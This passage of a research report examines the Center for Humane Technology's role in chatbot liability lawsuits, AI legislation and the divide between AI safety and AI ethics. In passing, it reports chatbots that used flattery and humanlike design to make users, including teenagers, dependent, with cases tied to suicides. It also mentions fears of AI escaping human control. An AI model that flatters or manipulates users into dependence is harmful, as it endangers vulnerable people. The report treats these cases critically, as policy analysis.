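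The case has not reached trial. In February 2026, a California court coordinated it with 11 others, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the cases, does not have to follow Conway's ruling, because a federal trial court in Florida cannot bind a state court in California. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported in July that the litigation could last for years.

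The lawsuit has already drawn regulators' attention. CHT records that the attorneys general of California and Delaware cited Adam's death in a letter to OpenAI in September 2025. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children, and one commissioner, Mark Meador, opened his statement with Adam's story. This is good evidence that the case mattered in Washington, but weaker evidence that CHT's publicity did, since the Raines spoke for themselves and *The New York Times* covered the lawsuit.

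### Bills in Congress and the states

A statute could settle questions about what companies are liable for that the courts may take years to decide. In 2024 CHT published a proposal for lawmakers, the Framework for Incentivizing Responsible AI, which it calls a "light-touch" approach that adapts existing product liability concepts to AI.

The AI LEAD Act would write a similar idea into federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. A business that uses someone else's model could also be liable if it substantially modified the model or deliberately misused it. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and in December 2026 the families in San Francisco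 were still arguing over the question it would settle. The bill's approach matches CHT's, but when CHT describes its own work on liability, it takes credit only for the framework.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would stop AI companies from punishing workers who report security flaws or serious dangers to the public, even if the company has broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. This bill does not appear to have become law either. CHT lists whistleblower protection among its four main policy aims. The bill would help insiders like those who telephoned Harris in 2023 only if they also took their warnings to the government or their own managers.

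States have moved faster, and CHT counts seven that introduced chatbot bills in 2025. It says that the influx "directly reflects" the attention drawn by cases such as Garcia's. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Garcia campaigned for the law, so CHT can claim an indirect connection to it through her case.

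CHT also supports laws against AI personhood, the legal status that lets an entity hold rights and bear duties. In the roadmap interview, Harris said nine states had introduced bills to restrict it. If an AI system were a legal person, its maker might argue that the system should be liable for the harm it causes, even though it would have no assets to pay damages. A company might also claim free-speech rights on the system's behalf.

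These bills guard against a fairly remote danger, since American courts do not treat chatbots as legal persons, and Character.AI based its defence on its users' rights. Utah has barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person since 2024. California's AB 316 deals with the blame problem more directly, because since January 2026 it has stopped companies from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own.

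Federal law may still override some of this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November the White House drafted an order telling the Department of Justice to challenge such laws, then reportedly put it on hold, according to Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws* (2025). President Trump signed a version in December. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do that. The order also called for federal legislation to replace state AI laws, except those on child safety. That exception would protect chatbot rules for minors more than it would protect a general duty of care.

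### When a company cannot pay, or nobody can sue

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had once valued the business at more than $1 billion.

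The lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." The bankruptcy may frighten other start-ups and their investors, but it also freezes most lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims must wait with its other creditors. The founders who chose the design had returned to Google two years earlier. The app will keep running under its new owner, and state attorneys general have told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy.

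The claim against Google therefore matters more than it first seemed. If a rich company that finances or licenses a risky product can be liable along with the start-up that sells it, it matters less that the start-up has little money. Conway allowed the claim to proceed, but the case settled before the claim could be tested at trial.

Liability has a deeper limit when the harm is irreversible. A family can prove what happened to one child and win compensation in court, but after a catastrophe the company responsible may be insolvent, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. An AI company can lose no more than it owns, so damages cannot make it take full account of a disaster that costs more. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy, in which courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones, and companies would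 have to carry insurance. Whistleblower laws and safety checks before release can work before the damage is done. CHT's roadmap goes further and calls for international limits.

### Verdicts and state lawsuits

CHT's strategy has had more success in court against social media. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. The verdict changes the damages that both sides expect in those cases, although it does not bind other courts. It also shows that families can win by proving negligence while courts are still deciding whether a platform's features count as a product.

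Since that victory, a California appeals court has refused to revive claims by four school districts against Meta, YouTube and other platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Individual users may therefore have a better chance in court than institutions that deal with the wider harm.

Harris says he and Raskin were already talking in 2013 about the need for a "big tobacco trial" for social media, and the case against Meta and YouTube rests on much the same diagnosis. But CHT does not list that case among the lawsuits it says it helped launch. Its most likely contribution was making the idea of addictive design familiar to the public and lawyers, an influence that is almost impossible to measure.

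The state lawsuits against OpenAI are more closely connected to CHT's work on chatbots. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. The states also say that it used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. A state does not have to wait for a bereaved family to sue, and it can act on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Iowa, for example, has brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

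CHT had emphasised flattery and humanlike design when it publicised the Raine case, and had spoken about the Character.AI case at a conference for attorneys general, so it had an opportunity to influence them. However, Bernard and Hendrix trace many of the claims to the states' earlier cases against Meta, which ended in a settlement in August, and note that the eight states have the same lawyers and long identical passages in their filings. The main charge also comes from consumer protection law, which punishes misleading claims about a product, while CHT's framework relies on product liability.

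## Where the Center stands between AI safety and AI ethics

CHT supports lawsuits over chatbots that befriended teenagers, and its founders warn that humanity may lose control of AI. Tristan Harris sees these as one problem. In April 2026 he said on Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense, that the arms race between AI companies is "the only story that matters". He blamed it for teenage suicides, lost jobs, the taking of copyrighted work and the military competition between countries. If he is right, changing the incentives behind the race would reduce all these harms, and people in AI safety and AI ethics would have good reason to work together.

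### One race behind many harms

In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris and Raskin describe the AI race as a cycle. A company releases an impressive model and attracts millions of users, which helps it raise money for researchers and data centres. The users' conversations also become training data. The company then trains a stronger model and starts again. Raskin says it is a "pet peeve" of his when people reduce this to profit. He and Harris point out that many AI companies lose money, and argue that these companies want dominance, partly because they fear being at the mercy of whoever gets there first.

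Several harms fit this cycle. A chatbot that a lonely teenager can't stop using brings in users and data. A company that holds back from automating jobs expects to lose to one that doesn't. And each company trains stronger models before anyone has learned to inspect the previous ones properly.

Competition explains other harms less well. One listener, a Black, neurodivergent woman with almost a decade of experience in big technology companies, told the podcast that she had applied for hundreds of jobs since 2023 and had hardly any interviews. She suspected that recruitment software was rejecting her. Raskin replied that competition pushes people out of decisions, because companies that keep people involved are slower. That may explain why an employer buys the software, but not why the software would reject her, which probably has more to do with the data behind it. Governments also have their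 own reasons to watch their citizens, and a company with no rivals could still lose control of a model.

The seven principles in the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* cover both present harms and catastrophic risk. The Center does not sort the principles into these two groups, but its examples make it fairly easy to do so.

| Principle | Harms CHT describes | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
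| Build AI safely and transparently | Skipped safety tests, products their makers don't fully understand, silenced employees | Both |
| Companies owe the public a duty of care | Foreseeable injuries, and legal manoeuvres to avoid answering for them | Mainly present |
| Centre design on human well-being | Emotional dependence, isolation, self-harm | Present |
| Don't automate away meaningful work | Layoffs, reduced hiring, loss of purpose | Present and growing |
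| Protect rights and freedom | Surveillance, fraud, fake sexual images, use of people's work without permission | Present |
| Agree on international limits | AI beyond human control, conflicts that escalate too fast for people to respond | Mainly catastrophic |
| Balance power over AI | A few companies and individuals deciding for everyone | Both |

Present harms get more space than future ones. The Center's summary of the roadmap does not use the word "extinction", although Harris uses it freely in interviews. On its page about *The AI Doc*, the Center shortens the sixth principle to a warning that AI could be "weaponized to surveil, manipulate, and destabilize", leaving out the loss of human control.

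### A shared cause with separate remedies

Even if one race causes all these harms, they may need different remedies. A company could give its companion chatbot every safeguard CHT asks for and still train a far more capable model. An international ban on training stronger models would leave today's chatbots as habit-forming as they are now.

A single remedy could work for both if it made racing less rewarding. Very large damages might do that, but Raskin said that copyright suits and liability for companion chatbots look like a deterrent until you realise the size of the prize, and then they are "just irrelevant collateral damage". In a hypothetical case, a company that sees a 1% chance of winning a trillion dollars would value that chance at $10 billion, which is fifty times a $200 million judgment. Liability wouldn't slow the race down, but it could still make the chatbot safer, because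 the company can add safeguards without leaving the race.

Independent testing and whistleblower protection apply more widely, because they can cover anything a company builds. An inspector can check the same model for flattery and for dangerous capabilities. The one-cause argument therefore supports a package of measures better than it supports any single one, and the Center for Humane Technology says in the roadmap that no single solution will be enough.

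Harris also hopes that companies will ask for rules that bind them all. When he announced that CHT had endorsed the AI LEAD Act, the product liability bill, he said that a co-founder of Anthropic had just told a conference he was willing to support that kind of liability but needed other companies to do the same. The theory of a race predicts this position, though a company gives up very little by supporting a bill on condition that its rivals do too.

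*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two kinds of harm in another way. It argues that the social and political damage AI already does can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. Harris says social media broke down "shared reality", and a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts will presumably find it harder to agree on a treaty about AI. On this argument, work on present harms reduces catastrophic risk indirectly, even if it doesn't involve the most capable models. However, the paper only proposes mechanisms and does not estimate the size of their effects.

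### Harris and the AI safety community

In about 2015 Harris attended a conference of effective altruists, though he was not one himself. He recalled on Making Sense that he was frustrated that they were "obsessed with this virtual risk called AI". He thought social media was already a runaway AI and they were ignoring it. AI ethics researchers now make a similar complaint about people like him.

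He now says he was "really wrong", because AI improved much faster than he had expected. The prospect of GPT-4 passing the bar exam changed his mind about how near the danger was. Effective altruists could fairly reply that they started early because such a danger needs years of preparation.

Harris's complaint that AI safety policy papers had not led to action has some support inside the field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a community that long preferred private meetings with officials to public campaigning. It cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose main criticisms of their own community included "overly theoretical argumentation" and insularity. Nate Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, have since turned to it, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders. The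 field has moved towards Harris's method, though he may not have influenced the change.

By then Harris had been working with safety groups for three years. The Daily Beast noted that he signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. CHT's page on *The AI Doc* lists groups it is "in alliance with", including the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The list also includes the children's advocacy group Fairplay and a group of engaged Buddhists. CHT doesn't explain what the alliance involves.

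The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 goes further in joining the two agendas. Chase Hardin of the Future of Life Institute describes its 33 principles in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). They include keeping humans in charge, refusing legal personhood to AI, and making executives criminally liable for some egregious harms. Harris endorsed the declaration, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the power of AI companies. The organisations shown on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include CHT, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In a poll, 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". That is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of which laws they would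 accept.

Some people in AI safety distrust such broad coalitions. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, fears that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction, which he thinks should be central. Alex McCoy of Humans First, another of CHT's allies, answers that the safety community can't match the industry's money unless it joins forces with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and children. He calls those issues symptoms of the same disease, much as Harris does. Transformer also cites a poll in which extinction came last among the public's worries about AI, so it may only get onto the agenda alongside other issues.

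Leicht does not mention CHT, but the shortened sixth principle suggests that his worry applies to it. Politicians can also split a coalition like this one. President Trump's executive order makes an exception for child safety, which suggests that Congress could give the parents what they want without regulating the most capable models.

Few safety writers have assessed CHT in detail. In *Movie Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly approves of Harris's part in *The AI Doc*. He credits Harris with admitting that the benefits of AI are real, and he finds it reasonable to look for a "narrow path" between releasing everything and shutting everything down. But he thinks the claim that the least careful lab wins is weak, because it assumes that the competitors are roughly level and that safety makes a model less useful, which he says has not been true so far. This matters for CHT's whole argument,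 because if customers prefer models that do what they are told, competition will reward some kinds of safety without any new law, though perhaps not the kinds that only matter in a disaster.

CHT's known grants don't place it wholly in the safety camp either. The Future of Life Institute's *Center for Humane Technology* (2023) confirms the $500,000 that Weiss-Blatt cited against CHT, but the Packard Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* (2025) records a larger grant of $600,000 over three years, mostly for general support. Packard is also a founding partner of Humanity AI, a fund that gave $500,000 each to AI Now and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

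### The case from AI ethics

The computer scientist Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues answered the pause letter within days. They argued that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do now, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power, and that the letter drew attention away from these harms to imaginary machines. Bender made a similar case that year with the sociologist Alex Hanna. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarises their argument that talk of existential risk diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits the interests of technology companies.

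Warnings about the dangers of AI can suit the companies that build it as advertising, which is Vinsel's point about "criti-hype". They can also shift the blame, because if the danger is a future machine that acts on its own, the company looks like a worried guardian instead of the party responsible. Such warnings do not seem to have held back Sam Altman or Elon Musk. Sam Harris observed on Making Sense that both were once among the most worried and now run two of the companies in the race.

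This criticism was aimed at the letter and at extinction talk in general, so it applies to Tristan Harris as a signatory but wasn't about CHT. AI progress since 2023 has weakened the criticism about exaggeration, but not the one about responsibility. Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that AI is "the first technology that thinks and makes its own decisions". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that humanlike descriptions can lead institutions to overstate the independence of AI systems and lose sight of the human decisions behind them. CHT campaigns against chatbots that seem human and against legal personhood for AI, and a company's lawyer could use Tristan Harris's statement against it. He could reasonably answer that a dog also acts on its own, and the law can still hold its owner liable for a bite. But he would have to explain this each time, and in interviews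 he usually doesn't.

Maria Farrell, a writer on technology and digital rights, discusses Harris and CHT by name in "The Prodigal Techbro" (The Conversationalist, 2020). The essay is about technology executives who discover that their former employers are harmful and are then welcomed as experts on reform. Farrell is "thrilled" that Harris is exposing his old employer, but asks why men like him receive invitations and funding while activists who never took the companies' money struggle to find work. She names several of these activists, including Nighat Dad, who defends online freedom in Pakistan, and Bianca Wylie, who fought Google's sister company over a development in Toronto. She argues that rewarding people who convert late gives others little reason to do the right thing early.

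Farrell also says that these converts skip the remorse and want only to "tweak the incentives", leaving the structure of the industry alone. The first charge fits Harris poorly, since he told Stanford students how long it took him to admit whom his own start-up really served. The second fits better, because CHT's theory centres on incentives, although making companies pay damages is more than a tweak. Her point about attention still holds, because Gebru and Bender both appear in *The AI Doc*, but the film ends with Harris's call to action. Mowshowitz dismisses much of their segment as "boogeymen", which suggests how little respect the two communities can have for each other.

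AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes a more philosophical case without mentioning CHT. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how some people weigh them. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Including a trillion people who might otherwise live in the future raises the figure above 10 billion, more than everyone now alive. By this reasoning, no present injustice can matter as much, even though the 1% is only a guess. Loi et al. add that such risks don't threaten business, because companies keep their profits if AI stays under control and profits no longer matter if it doesn't.

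Some of this criticism doesn't apply to CHT. Its lawsuits do threaten business, and Harris rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, noting that countries have chosen not to build cobalt bombs. But he also calls AI a "negative infinity of risk", and Loi and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning, in which one infinite loss outweighs everything else. They would probably be more comfortable with the indirect link between the two kinds of harm, since they sketch one themselves, in which violations of rights weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against larger threats.

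CHT and its critics in AI ethics often make similar practical demands. Both want companies to answer for the harm they do and object to a few firms holding so much power. The roadmap calls for a living wage and for people to control the use of their data and likeness. CHT has interviewed Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against discrimination by AI, and Harris recommended her work to the listener who suspected recruitment software. Still, neither her group nor Gebru's institute is on CHT's list of allies.

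### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do. As intended, the headlines about existential threat raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how those headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

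| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction talk distracted people, these numbers should be negative, and only one is. That result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051 after correction for multiple tests), and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The only statistically significant change was the rise of 0.18 in February. In June, participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

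This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But a person can rate two worries highly without giving anything up, while senators and foundations have to divide a limited number of hearings and a limited amount of money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which is where critics such as Gebru see the problem. The participants also read the headlines only once, whereas the public has been hearing about extinction for years.

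Evidence about institutions is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that extinction talk creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. American states passed laws on chatbots in the same years that extinction became a public issue. That counts somewhat against the idea that concern about extinction crowds out action on present harms, though nobody knows what the states would have done otherwise.

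Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly collaborate within their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. When they left out the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a field rose to almost 90%. The study covers only academic authors, so campaigners may be more or less divided. The 83% also overstates the division, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by their vocabulary, and 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.
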